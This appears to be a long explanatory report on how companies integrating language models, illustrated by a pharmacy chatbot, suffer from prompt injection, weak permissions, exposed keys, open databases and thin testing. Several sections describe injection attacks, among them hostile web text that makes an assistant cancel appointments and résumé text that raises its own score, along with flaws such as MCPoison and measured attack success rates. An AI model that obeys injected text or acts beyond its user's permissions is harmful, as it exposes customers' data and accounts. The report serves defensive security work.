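A web developer who has built customer accounts has written such checks before and needs no machine learning to write them again. Her server should apply them to the model's requests at least as strictly as to the customer's, because anyone who can put text in front of the model can influence what it requests. She may not realise this, because she chose the model, pays for it and gave it its instructions, so it feels like part of her own software.

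The rule doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a permission that the assistant legitimately has. If customers can cancel their own appointments through the chat, a hostile sentence in a web page that the assistant reads could make it cancel one, and the booking system would accept the request as valid. OWASP recommends building a user-approval step into the tool itself, but that works only if people read what they approve. Huang and colleagues describe programmers who get tired of clicking and approve a whole batch of actions at once, including a malicious one. The pharmacy would do better to ask customers to confirm only cancellations, not every lookup.

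Restricting permissions also cannot stop outside text from distorting a model's judgement. A résumé containing instructions that raise its score breaks no access rule, because the system is meant to read and score résumés. Nor does a false leaflet that changes an assistant's advice about doses. In such cases the integrator depends much more on the model's ability to resist manipulation, on control over what it reads, and on people who check the results.

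### Flaws in two deployed products

Huang and colleagues compared seven widely used products that connect models to tools, mostly for writing software. Two of the products had documented flaws in 2025 that involved permissions as much as the model.

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, can connect to outside tools through a configuration file, which may come with a project that someone else wrote. Cursor asked the user to approve such a connection only once. In a flaw known as MCPoison, an attacker could use a poisoned configuration to run commands repeatedly on the programmer's computer after that approval, because it still applied to things the user had not agreed to. Cursor's makers responded with fixes, including in version 1.3, but Huang and colleagues still consider its trust in outside tools risky when a project comes from a stranger. A sound repair for this type of flaw ties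 an approval to the exact content the user saw, so that any change requires a new approval.

Google's Gemini CLI is an assistant that runs commands in a programmer's terminal. Hostile text could reach it through pasted logs or bug report titles, and flaws in the product then let an attacker run code or send data out without the user noticing. Google patched the flaws, tightened the rules on which tools may run, and added layers of defence against indirect prompt injection.

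These cases show what attackers could have done, but not how many people they harmed. They also count against a simple version of the bottleneck claim, because Google trains leading models and its product still had such flaws. Expertise in machine learning evidently does not prevent them.

Still, Huang and colleagues rated the model providers' own products as less risky overall. They rated two Anthropic products low to medium risk and Gemini CLI medium. Of the other makers' products, they rated Cursor and Continue medium to high, Cline high, and Langflow anywhere from low to high depending on how people use it. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, based partly on published reports, and seven products are too few to establish a pattern. But they fit the idea that integration is the weaker part, even among specialist software firms.

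### How often attackers fool current models

The latest detailed figures come from system cards, the reports that providers publish with new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with about 1,800 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of cases with a single attempt and in 1.0% with up to 15 attempts. With up to 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most others.

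OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, again within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. Comparing products by such numbers requires knowing how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt.

Anthropic's other tests show how much the setting matters. Its filters inspect what tools return before the model acts on it.

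| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without injection filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% (with a further check on actions) |
| Writing code | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Writing code, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The stronger attacker is a program that Gray Swan trained on the same scenarios used in the test. With 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 38 of 40, and the filters lowered that only to 36. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers usually don't know the target system in advance and risk detection when they keep trying. The company describes the filters as safeguards in its own products, so an integrator should not assume they come with the API.

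If 10 of the pharmacy's 10,000 daily conversations contained an attack, a 0.1% success rate would mean one successful attack every 100 days. A rate of 12.80% would mean more than one a day, and 56.87% would mean between five and six. The coding figures are probably far too high for a pharmacy, but the benchmark figure may be too low, because an attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it. Nobody will notice the attacker's first 15 attempts among 10,000 conversations unless someone has set up monitoring for them.

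The developer therefore cannot know the rate of successful attacks on her software to within a factor of a hundred, but she can know what an attack would expose, because she set the software's permissions. Four successful attacks a year are too many if each would expose every customer's record, while several a day hardly matter if they would expose only the attacker's own bookings.

### Whether better models will make this knowledge unnecessary

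Models are improving quickly enough that a developer might reasonably wonder whether to wait for better ones. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers who targeted Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen, with no safeguards in place, had a 78.6% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind of task, attackers who made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios succeeded in two of them (14%). The attacks may have differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

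Even the alarming result in the coding test partly supports the optimists. When Anthropic's cybersecurity filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in place of Fable 5.1. The older model answered about 64% of the requests in that test, and every successful attack was against it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

However, this also means that integrators who bought the best model were not guaranteed answers from it. Many integrators will buy a cheaper model instead, because it books appointments just as well. They will get the robustness of today's most robust models only when the models they can afford have it, and a product that nobody maintains may never get it.

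Even if models never again mistook data for instructions, a more basic problem would remain, because a model cannot tell from a message who sent it. The pharmacy's assistant cannot tell whether the person typing is the patient, her husband or a stranger. In Roy and colleagues' screening system, an administrator may waive a requirement but an ordinary recruiter may not, even if they type the same request. The model cannot solve this by refusing everyone, which would block legitimate exceptions, or by trusting everyone, which would make it useless as a control. Only the application has a record of who has logged in and what that person may do, and even a model that uses this information well must get it from the application.

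Better models may well make most of this section's advice unnecessary for an assistant that can access only public leaflets. Developers of other assistants could be tempted to relax the limits on permissions as models improve. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, advises developers to assume that an AI system will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to enforce limits on what it can reach and do. Suppose a new model cuts successful attacks to a tenth, and the pharmacy responds by letting its assistant change prescriptions and issue refunds. If each successful attack now does 20 times as much damage, the expected harm has doubled.

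## Exposed keys, open databases and apps without a login

An attacker doesn't need to fool a model if he can use the developer's account with the provider or read the customer database directly. These cases are not covered by the formula for expected harm and come from ordinary security errors, most of which are older than language models. As early as 2015, researchers found more than 1,000 Android apps that contained readable keys to cloud services, according to Gao and colleagues' study of iPhone apps.

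### How iPhone apps give away access to a model

The provider uses a secret key to identify the pharmacy as the paying customer. The key is safe on the chain's server but would not be safe inside a phone app. Encryption hides an app's traffic from strangers on the same network, but the phone's owner can install a certificate that lets their computer read it. Anyone who downloads an app can therefore see most of what it sends.

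Gao and colleagues tested the 444 apps in their sample that had a working language-model feature. For each app, a tester sent a fixed message to the model while a computer recorded the traffic. The researchers' software then resent the recorded request from outside the app, with a harmless new message. If the request still worked, they counted the app as exploitable.

By this measure, 282 of the 444 apps (64%) let an outsider use a model at the developer's expense. All attempts to read the traffic of another 85 apps failed, so the true share may be higher.

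| What the app exposed | Apps | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| A weak access token | 136 (48%) | Use the model through the developer's server until the token stops working |
| A server that does not ask who is calling | 92 (33%) | Use the model through that server for as long as it runs |
| The provider's key itself | 54 (19%) | Use the developer's account directly until he cancels the key |

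Exposing the key is the simplest mistake. The developer puts the key in the app, the app calls the provider directly, and an outsider copies the key from a single request. OpenAI had issued 42 of the 54 exposed keys and Google seven. In 28 of these apps, the request also revealed the developer's system prompt, because a provider's API takes the key and the instructions together. A competitor could use the prompt to copy the product.

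The 92 developers with open servers had avoided that mistake by keeping the key on a server, as providers recommend, but their servers forwarded requests from anyone who knew the address. In one chat app, each request also included the model name and system prompt, so an outsider could change both and use the server for any purpose.

Other servers require an *access token*, a temporary pass unrelated to the tokens in which providers measure text. The server issues a pass to each copy of the app and should reject it once it expires. One app with more than 100,000 user ratings issued passes valid for 100 years. Another app's passes expired after an hour, but its server still accepted one 128 days later.

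The token figure is the least alarming of the three. Anyone can get a new token by installing the app, so a token that works outside the app does not prove that the developer did anything wrong. The damage depends on how many requests the server allows each user, which the researchers could not measure because they sent only one test request per app. Excluding the token cases leaves 146 apps, a third of those tested. Some of their servers may also have had spending limits that a single request would not reveal.

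The developer pays for the abuse. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which the security company Sysdig put the potential loss from stolen model access at more than $46,000 a day. The apps' users lose little directly, because a key to a model does not normally open a customer database, though the study did not look for user data. They may lose the service if the developer runs out of money or the provider suspends the account.

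### How many developers repaired the flaw

Gao and colleagues notified all 282 developers through the App Store's contact channel and repeated the recorded requests 90 days later.

| Result after 90 days | Apps |
|---|---|
| Server refused the request | 78 (28%) |
| Model still answered | 66 (23%) |
| Server no longer reachable | 83 (29%) |
| Usage limit or other error | 55 (20%) |

The paper's abstract describes the 72% of apps that did not refuse the request as still exploitable, but the retest confirmed this for only 23%. The 28% repair rate is probably also too high, because in 51 of the 78 apps counted as repaired, the server rejected an access token that had since expired, which it might have done without any repair. In the other 27, developers clearly acted, cancelling a key in 15 and adding a check to an open server in 12.

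Of the 66 apps that still responded, 31 had open servers and at most five had an exposed key. This may be because cancelling a key takes minutes, while adding a check to an open server means changing both the server and the app.

In 222 of the 282 apps, the developer had followed the best-known piece of advice and put a server between the app and the provider, but had not correctly checked who was calling the server. That check is ordinary web development and requires no knowledge of models. Eric Gao, the undergraduate who led the study, says in Wake Forest University's *Developers beware* that developers add AI to impress users and "don't have security in mind". That explanation is more general than the results suggest, and the study did not ask developers what they were thinking.

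### Apps by people who may not program at all

An *AI app builder* turns a description in plain language into working software and publishes it on the web. A pharmacist could use one to make a sign-up page for flu vaccinations in an afternoon without telling the chain's developer. Many of these apps contain no language model, so scans of them measure the safety of AI-written software more than the safety of AI products. But people can also use these builders to make customer chatbots with the same kind of database.

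Lovable, a Stockholm company, runs one such builder. Many apps made with it store their data in Supabase, a database service. At the pharmacy, the customer's browser sends requests to the chain's server, and only the server queries the database. A Supabase app often lets the browser query the database directly, with a key that every visitor receives. This is safe if the database has rules about which rows each user may read, a feature called *row-level security*. Without them, anyone who copies the key from the page can read the whole table.

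KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a search for Lovable apps with open databases by Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, and the newspaper Handelsblatt. The researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive, but examined only the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in.

That alone is not a leak, because a shop's price list, for example, has to load for everyone. Records from 7,403 of the sites contained email addresses, some of which were public contact addresses or test data. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) attributes the often-repeated figure of 4,000 leaking apps to a classifier that looked for privacy-sensitive content. That is about 12% of the apps examined. KIberblick adds that the archive is not a representative sample of Lovable apps.

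The serious leaks included more than 80,000 forum profiles, more than 200,000 chat messages, and over 1,000 records with passport numbers. The researchers did not download whole databases, so the full extent may be larger. Unlike a stolen key, an open database costs its owner nothing at first, so the owner gets no unexpected bill as a warning. The people whose data is exposed bear the harm.

Two other scans in November tested whether strangers could open the apps. Grok Build is an app builder from SpaceXSI, formerly xAI (Le Monde Informatique, *Grok Build*, 2026). The security company Claroc tested 43,551 addresses of Grok Build apps, of which 37,571 were live and 35,578 opened without a login. Most were games, calculators and advertising pages, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Grok Build被曝数据暴露*, 2026). Claroc estimates that 650 to 800 contained private data, including patients'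 test results and staff passwords written into the code. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) mentions the clinical briefing of an intensive care patient.

ChatGPT Sites is OpenAI's equivalent. In ten minutes, the company Pluto Security collected 16,666 sites made with it from search engines, archives and other public sources, and 12,830 opened without a login. *Программистов сократить, ChatGPT раздать менеджерам. Что могло пойти не так?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the researchers confirmed exposed data by hand at 27 organisations. One site contained details of 207 sales meetings held by a Fortune 500 company, and another had the phone numbers and birth dates of 425 residents of a housing complex. Some makers had added their own login form, but the page sent the data to the browser before anyone logged in.

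| Scan | Open without a login | With private data | Basis for the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable (Crissy Field) | 24,664 of 34,545 | About 4,000 | Classifier's estimate |
| Grok Build (Claroc) | 35,578 of 37,571 | 650 to 800 | Researchers' estimate |
| ChatGPT Sites (Pluto Security) | 12,830 of 16,666 | 27 organisations | Confirmed by hand |

The figures that matter are in the last column, but they cannot be used to rank the three builders, because a Lovable app counted as "open" if it returned database records, while an app from the other two counted if a page loaded. The 27 organisations are only the confirmed cases, so the real number is probably higher.

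All three scans came from security companies, which gain customers from alarming numbers. Crissy Field, for example, sells security reviews. The exposed passport numbers are real, but the headline figures deserve suspicion. In May 2026 the security company Red Access reported 380,000 publicly reachable apps and other files from several builders. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) describes the same 5,000 as apps that looked corporate, of which more than 2,000 held sensitive data. By either account, roughly 1% or less of the 380,000 contained sensitive data.

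The problem extends beyond Lovable. In September the security company UpGuard reported 16,326 Supabase databases that anyone could read, more than half of them with personal data, and blamed apps written by AI coding agents (Loupia, 2026, *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*). UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites, according to Abbi Labs, a company that sells scans of such apps. By that count, roughly 5% of the sites had a readable database and 3% had one with personal data. UpGuard looked only for a table called "users", so it will have missed databases without a table of that name.

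### The maker's mistake or the platform's default

Lovable told Handelsblatt that the whole industry has this problem, and its documentation makes users responsible for the security of their apps. In 2025, a public register of software flaws listed missing access rules in Lovable's apps as a critical vulnerability. Lovable objected that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025).

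The objection is reasonable for a customer who can program. But to a customer who can't, an app with no access rules looks the same as a safe one. She logs in, sees her own bookings, and has no reason to suspect that a stranger can see them too. If she has never heard of row-level security, she can't ask for it. Lovable was in a much better position to notice the missing rules, because its software wrote the app and connected the database.

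Lovable automatically checks for missing rules when someone publishes an app. It runs a more thorough scan only if the maker starts one, and it warns that neither guarantees security. Supabase went further by changing the default. Since 30 October 2026, its data interface no longer exposes new tables automatically, Abbi Labs reports. Such a change reaches thousands of integrators at once, as secure defaults in web frameworks did earlier. But existing tables keep their old access, so the apps that Crissy Field found may stay open until their makers act.

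A sharing menu is easier for makers to understand than a database rule, but its default still matters. When Claroc's researchers published an app from a test account, Grok Build had preselected access for anyone with the link. Researchers or attackers can search for these links in the records that some services keep of web addresses computers look up, though a maker might think nobody could guess a link that contains random characters.

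SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts default to "only me". Both descriptions may be accurate if different accounts have different defaults. Employees of SpaceXSI and its sister company X owned 24 of the open apps, and one of these showed a sales map with 594 customer accounts. If their accounts did default to private, the employees had changed the setting themselves. SpaceXSI took the 24 apps offline after Claroc reported them, but has not announced what it did about customers' apps.

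ChatGPT Sites are private by default, but Pluto Security found 12,830 open ones. Somebody presumably chose to share each one, perhaps so that a colleague could see it without logging in. The default may still have prevented leaks, but private sites rarely turn up in search engines, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many there are or how many leaks were prevented.

Companies that run AI software on their own servers also inherit its unsafe default settings. In *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), the company Mysterium VPN reports 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where AI software accepts requests) on the open internet. Only 2% had a login at the web-server level. Some of the others may have had their own login page, so the remaining 98% were not necessarily open to strangers. In a separate scan, the security company Intruder found many freshly installed AI services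 with no login. It read the source code of several and found that authentication was off by default. Some of these installations exposed real user data.

Other exposures come from the platform an app is built on. A flaw in the database interface of Adalo, a platform for building apps without code, let any logged-in user retrieve the complete user records of any Adalo app. CERT Coordination Center's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) reports that the flaw affected more than one million apps and that their developers could neither prevent the exposure nor fix it.

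These cases support a narrower version of the bottleneck claim. Integration errors are common and some do real harm, but much of the work of preventing them falls to a few platforms rather than to thousands of inexperienced app makers. The platforms' default settings matter so much because their customers lack expertise.

### Whether AI coding tools make integration code safer

The answer probably depends on the kind of flaw. In a classic *injection flaw*, the program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs that text as part of the command. The mistake is visible in the code and the repair is much the same in every program, so a coding model can learn the safe version from many examples.

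When an access rule is missing, no single line of code looks wrong. Whoever writes the code has to know that every visitor may read the opening hours but only one customer may read a given booking. A pharmacist who asks for "a page where people can book flu jabs" has not mentioned this. A good developer would ask about it or assume it, and a coding model may too, but the app will work in a demonstration with or without the rule. Models could therefore become very good at avoiding injection flaws while still leaving databases open.

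The 2026 scans are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Crissy Field and UpGuard both found missing or faulty access rules, but that is what they were looking for. An outsider can check whether a database table is readable by sending one harmless request, whereas testing for an injection flaw means attacking the website. The scans would therefore find many more missing rules than injection flaws even if both were equally common.

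Broader vendor scans can also mislead. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers apps that used Supabase and came from five AI coding tools. About half of the 6,185 flaws were minor or informational. At least one critical flaw appeared in 173 apps, or 16%, which is a more useful figure than the 98% in the title.

None of these scans compares AI-written apps with similar handwritten ones, so they cannot show whether AI has raised or lowered the quality of code. People who code by hand also forget access rules. A fair test would give the same specification to developers with AI tools, developers without them, and people who cannot program, then count injection flaws and missing access rules separately. Without AI, people who cannot program would often have no app, so the number of open databases can grow even while the average quality of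 code improves.

According to Red Access's chief executive, quoted by SOFX, employees generate an app and start using it for real work without a security check or permission. He compares the result to an earlier wave of leaks, when companies mistakenly left cloud storage open to the web. The app builder Replit has since announced a tool that lets a company find risky apps across its account and fix them in bulk.

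AI can also find missing checks. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* describes one that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in Supabase's own software. Organisations that use Supabase can decide how much of their data its AI assistant may read. The server looked up this permission for the organisation named in a request, then gave the assistant access to the project named in the same request without checking that the project belonged to that organisation. A member of two organisations could therefore name the more permissive one and have the assistant read the other's data.

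Claude rated the flaw as medium severity, and one discovery is little evidence of how many such flaws a model would miss. But the scans keep finding this kind of flaw, and in this case the code came from a specialist database company. The same type of model could check a pharmacist's sign-up page before it goes online, if she or the app builder asks it to. She can also test for the most common flaw without programming. KIberblick recommends logging in with an account that should have no access and seeing what it shows.

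## What integrators know about failures and how they test for them

A developer can discover an open database by logging in with an account that should have no access, but no single check will show whether an assistant gives safe advice about medicines. Somebody has to think of the ways the assistant could fail and test each one more times than seems necessary.

The evidence suggests that integrators have heard of the ways models fail but don't look for these failures in their own products. There is much less support for the claim that integrators don't understand how models fail if it means that they have never heard of the failures.

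### Concern without preparation

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 developers who build software on models that someone else trained. (This is not the team that tested the iPhone apps.) The researchers surveyed 86 people about the themes from the interviews and used the same themes to sort 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI.

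These developers knew about the dangers. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees brought up harmful or biased output, eight mentioned leaks of private data, and eight mentioned unreliable answers. On average, survey respondents rated the importance of every listed concern between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5.

They did much less about these concerns when choosing a model. Only five of the 16 described looking up a model's known weaknesses, and three described working out which users or topics needed special care. At the pharmacy, that would mean realising, before picking a model, that some of the customers it advises will be pregnant or twelve years old. These counts come only from the interviews, because the survey left out practices that few interviewees had mentioned.

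Half of the interviewees instead trusted the companies behind their models and data to have dealt with such problems. One said that many people choose Meta, and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". A provider's reputation is some evidence about how well it trained the model, but the integrator supplies the leaflets, permissions and system prompt, so the reputation is no evidence about those.

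Most of the testing came later. Fourteen of the 16 tested for failures, using methods that ranged from trying a few random questions to combining automatic scores with human review. One developer admitted he dealt with the problems he saw but not with those he hadn't expected. Asking users about failures was the least common practice in the survey, and 13% of respondents never did it.

The developers rated "irresponsible and unintended use" as the least important concern. This category includes relying on a model's output without checking it and using software for medical purposes without the necessary certification. Such use occurred in 270 of the 874 incidents (31%), which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that developers give it too little attention.

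The mismatch is weaker than it looks. Scores ranged only from 4.21 to 4.56, so respondents rated the concerns almost equally, and 81% still called this one very or extremely important. The database also collects failures that outsiders can see. A company that fires people on its software's recommendation gets into the news, while a flaw in a training dataset rarely does. What developers do is better evidence. In the survey, 27% gave testing a low priority when the concern was misuse, compared with 16% when it was the model's own behaviour.

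When the researchers asked about obstacles, 86% of respondents agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were a challenge, and 83% agreed that staff shortages were. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied with staff shortages for the highest average score. The 86% is weaker evidence of a knowledge gap than it seems, because respondents agreed with nearly everything on the list. Even the obstacle with the least agreement, the trade-off between performance and preventing failures, got 64%. Only three of the 16 interviewees had raised a knowledge gap themselves, and one of those was talking about the software's users.

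The researchers excluded anyone without experience in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind these models, so the pharmacy's developer could not have taken part in this survey. Nine of the 16 interviewees listed a PhD as their degree, and the group averaged about four years of deep-learning experience. These were mostly integrators with some expertise, and their preparation was still thin, so training web developers in machine learning would probably not solve the problem by itself.

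An employer's rules may matter as much as what a developer knows. Company policy required one interviewee to encrypt datasets before sending them anywhere. Another, in a small team, relied on a verbal agreement that nobody would take devices with sensitive data out of the office.

### Teams that limit their agents instead of measuring them

The best evidence that some integrators understand these failures comes from teams already running agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conducted 20 case studies and an online survey between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 described systems in production or being piloted. Respondents could skip any question, so some percentages are based on few answers.

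| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The team uses a model without training it further | 70% | 14 of 20 case studies |
| The team has no benchmark | 75% | 15 of 20 case studies |
| People check the system's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The system retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | About 29 survey answers |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |

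A *benchmark* here is a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. Teams without one still test their agents by collecting user feedback, monitoring the running system, and running A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. These methods can show which version saves more time, but they are bad at finding rare, dangerous answers, because a user has to receive one and notice that it is wrong. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, learns of the agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

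Integrators have understandable reasons for not having a benchmark. Regulated fields have little public data to build one from, and two of the teams spent months collecting and labelling their own data. When each client wants a different product, a benchmark for one may be useless for the next.

The interviewed teams put correct output ahead of security. In the survey, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, while only 3% chose governance. This is a little worrying because more than two-thirds of the systems handle confidential data. But about half of the systems serve the company's own employees, who are less likely than strangers to attack them, and several teams had already designed their systems to reduce the danger.

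Six teams give their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live computer systems and proposes repairs, which an engineer carries out. Three teams run their agents in a *sandbox*, a separate environment where mistakes can't affect the real system. Another team wrote its own set of restricted functions and lets its agent use only those. One team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it, the rule that would protect the pharmacy's bookings. That team still finds this difficult because the agent can get around the restrictions when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

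Such limits make sense because nobody can measure the model's failure rate well. A permission check is ordinary software that handles the same request the same way every time, so a developer can test it with a few cases. Once an agent can't delete records, its developers no longer need to know how often the model would try to. They understand the model's failures well enough not to rely on it, even if they don't know how a neural network works.

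Read-only access does not prevent harmful answers. An assistant that can't change any records can still tell a customer to take the wrong dose. Human checking is also harder to apply in the pharmacy. A nurse or an engineer can review what an agent proposes before acting on it, but in a public chat with 10,000 conversations a day, only the customer reads most answers, and he can't easily check them because he asked about something he didn't know.

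### Bad results that nobody can act on

Developers who do test may not know what to do with the results. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people, including engineers, designers and marketing staff, who work on products built mostly on rented models. Twelve began by trying the product and judging it by feel, which they called "vibe checks". Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 consulted experts in the subject. One said some teams launch without evaluating at all.

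Vibe checks can be careful. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results with each character's voice in mind, and scored them in a large spreadsheet. van der Maden and colleagues argue that researchers should help people make such judgements more systematic instead of replacing them with metrics. That makes sense for tone or humour, where there is no correct answer. But if an assistant gets a drug's maximum dose wrong once in a thousand times, it will still seem fine in a vibe check.

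Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had evaluation results but could not work out what to change, which is the gap the title refers to. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted her criticism but could not tell from her reaction whether to change the tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Another interviewee's company measured *groundedness*, or how far the retrieved documents support an answer. She asked the developers what they would do about a score of 0.5. They offered to "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product.

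Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answers 12 of 100 questions about medicines wrongly. The leaflets may be out of date, the search may be picking the wrong leaflet, the system prompt may be unclear, or the model may be too weak. These are the interacting components that Neumann and Singh describe. The developer can separate some of the causes by putting the right leaflet into the prompt by hand and asking the 12 questions again. If most of the errors disappear, the search was probably at fault.

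That is an example of van der Maden and colleagues' advice to change one thing at a time and write down the effect. They also suggest deciding early on how each component is most likely to fail, how anyone would notice, and what could be adjusted. This work takes time but no machine-learning expertise. One interviewee said that when the findings arrive late, the company launches anyway and promises to deal with the problems afterwards, but nobody ever pays for the work.

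Better-resourced teams have similar trouble. Google's NotebookLM team found that it couldn't tell from ordinary ratings whether the podcasts its product generated were entertaining.

### Who is missing from these studies

All three studies reached people who can talk about their work with AI for an hour, or who spend time where researchers recruit. Some worked in small organisations, but the studies included hardly any ordinary small businesses or people who build apps without programming.

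| Study | Whom the researchers reached | Who is missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, personal contacts, and IT workers on a survey platform | Anyone without deep-learning experience (survey) |
| Pan and colleagues | Technical staff, 15 of 20 cases from late-stage or mature organisations | Small ordinary businesses, non-programmers |
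| van der Maden and colleagues | Engineers, researchers, designers and marketers, 6 of 19 in organisations of 50 people or fewer | People building an app alone without programming |

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals published in May 2026, has a much larger sample but covers using agents at work rather than building products for customers. Usage had risen from 31% to 59% in a year. Sixty per cent of respondents block agents from making unapproved changes to a system, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on their own. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%, and for security it fell from 56% to 44%.

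Programmers are evidently cautious when an agent can damage their own code. They may be less careful with a customer chatbot, whose mistakes harm other people. Stack Overflow also reports that 28% of respondents had used the app builder Lovable and 27% had used its competitor Replit, each up 22 percentage points since 2025. But people who answer surveys on a programmers' website are not representative of pharmacists who use the same tools.

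Students come closer to the missing group. In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built and deployed applications with language models for a university course. The students had to adapt the usual software testing methods, and combined reasoning about the code with checks of the application's behaviour. This suggests beginners can learn to test such applications. But the students were writing reports for a course, whereas the pharmacy's developer has a manager who wants the assistant online by Monday.

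These samples probably make integrators look more careful than they are. People who agree to be interviewed about testing are likely to care about it, and all three studies rely on what participants said they did. Measured behaviour can look worse. At most 28% of the iPhone app developers, for example, had repaired the flaw 90 days after a warning. But careless testing might do less harm at a small firm, where the assistant may only answer questions from a public leaflet, than at a bank. Nobody has given the same faulty assistant to machine-learning specialists, web developers and people who can't program, and counted the faults each group finds. Without that comparison, attributing the bottleneck to missing expertise is mostly a guess.

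### What a successful demonstration proves

Suppose the developer tries 60 typical questions before launch and gets 60 good answers. The assistant could still have a surprisingly high failure rate, even though she may feel that she has tested it thoroughly.

If the assistant fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If an application fails 5% of the time, the chance that it passes 60 tests in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. By the usual convention, a test result rules out a failure rate only if that rate would produce a result at least that good less than 5% of the time. Sixty passes in a row therefore rule out failure rates above about 5%, but not lower ones. At 10,000 conversations a day, a 5% failure rate would mean 500 bad answers daily.

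The model in the earlier example failed in 0.1% of conversations, or ten times a day. The chance that it passes all 60 tests in the demonstration is 0.999⁶⁰, or 94%. The demonstration will therefore nearly always succeed, even if ten failures a day is too many for launch.

For small failure rates, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate that a test with *n* passes and no failures cannot rule out. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 passes without a failure.

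| Passes in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Bad answers a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If she allows for one failure, she needs more tests, about 4,750, to show a failure rate below 0.1%. She should choose the number in advance, because if she keeps testing until the total looks good, she will eventually get the result she wants. Repairing the fault changes the product slightly, so strictly speaking she has to start the count again.

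Running 3,000 conversations by computer is fairly easy, but somebody has to judge the answers, which would take a pharmacist 50 hours at a minute each. A second model can screen the answers first. Suppose it catches every bad answer but also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. If 0.1% of the answers are bad, it would flag about 33 of the 3,000, including three bad ones, and the pharmacist could read the flagged answers in about half an hour.

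The second model will miss some bad answers too, perhaps because it makes the same mistake about a drug as the first. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed therefore send experts every answer their judge model scored with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. The pharmacy could do the same with real conversations after launch, if its customers' privacy allows it.

The calculation also leaves out attackers and assumes that the test questions resemble what customers ask. Asking one question 3,000 times shows only that the assistant can answer that question. Some of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to imagine what users would ask, or tested only the "happy path", where everything goes as planned.

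Knowing the subject can save a lot of testing. Suppose one customer in 100 is pregnant and the assistant always gives pregnant customers the wrong advice. A random sample of 60 conversations has a 55% chance of including no pregnant customers. A pharmacist who thinks of pregnancy will find the fault the first time she asks about it. Her list of difficult cases can't show how often the assistant fails overall, so the developer still needs the random sample. But a developer who has only one afternoon should probably spend it with the pharmacist.

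### When the model changes

Even 3,000 passes apply to only one version of the model, so the results become outdated when that version is replaced. The version behind an API address can change without any action by the developer, as with GPT-5, and a fixed version works only until the provider retires it.

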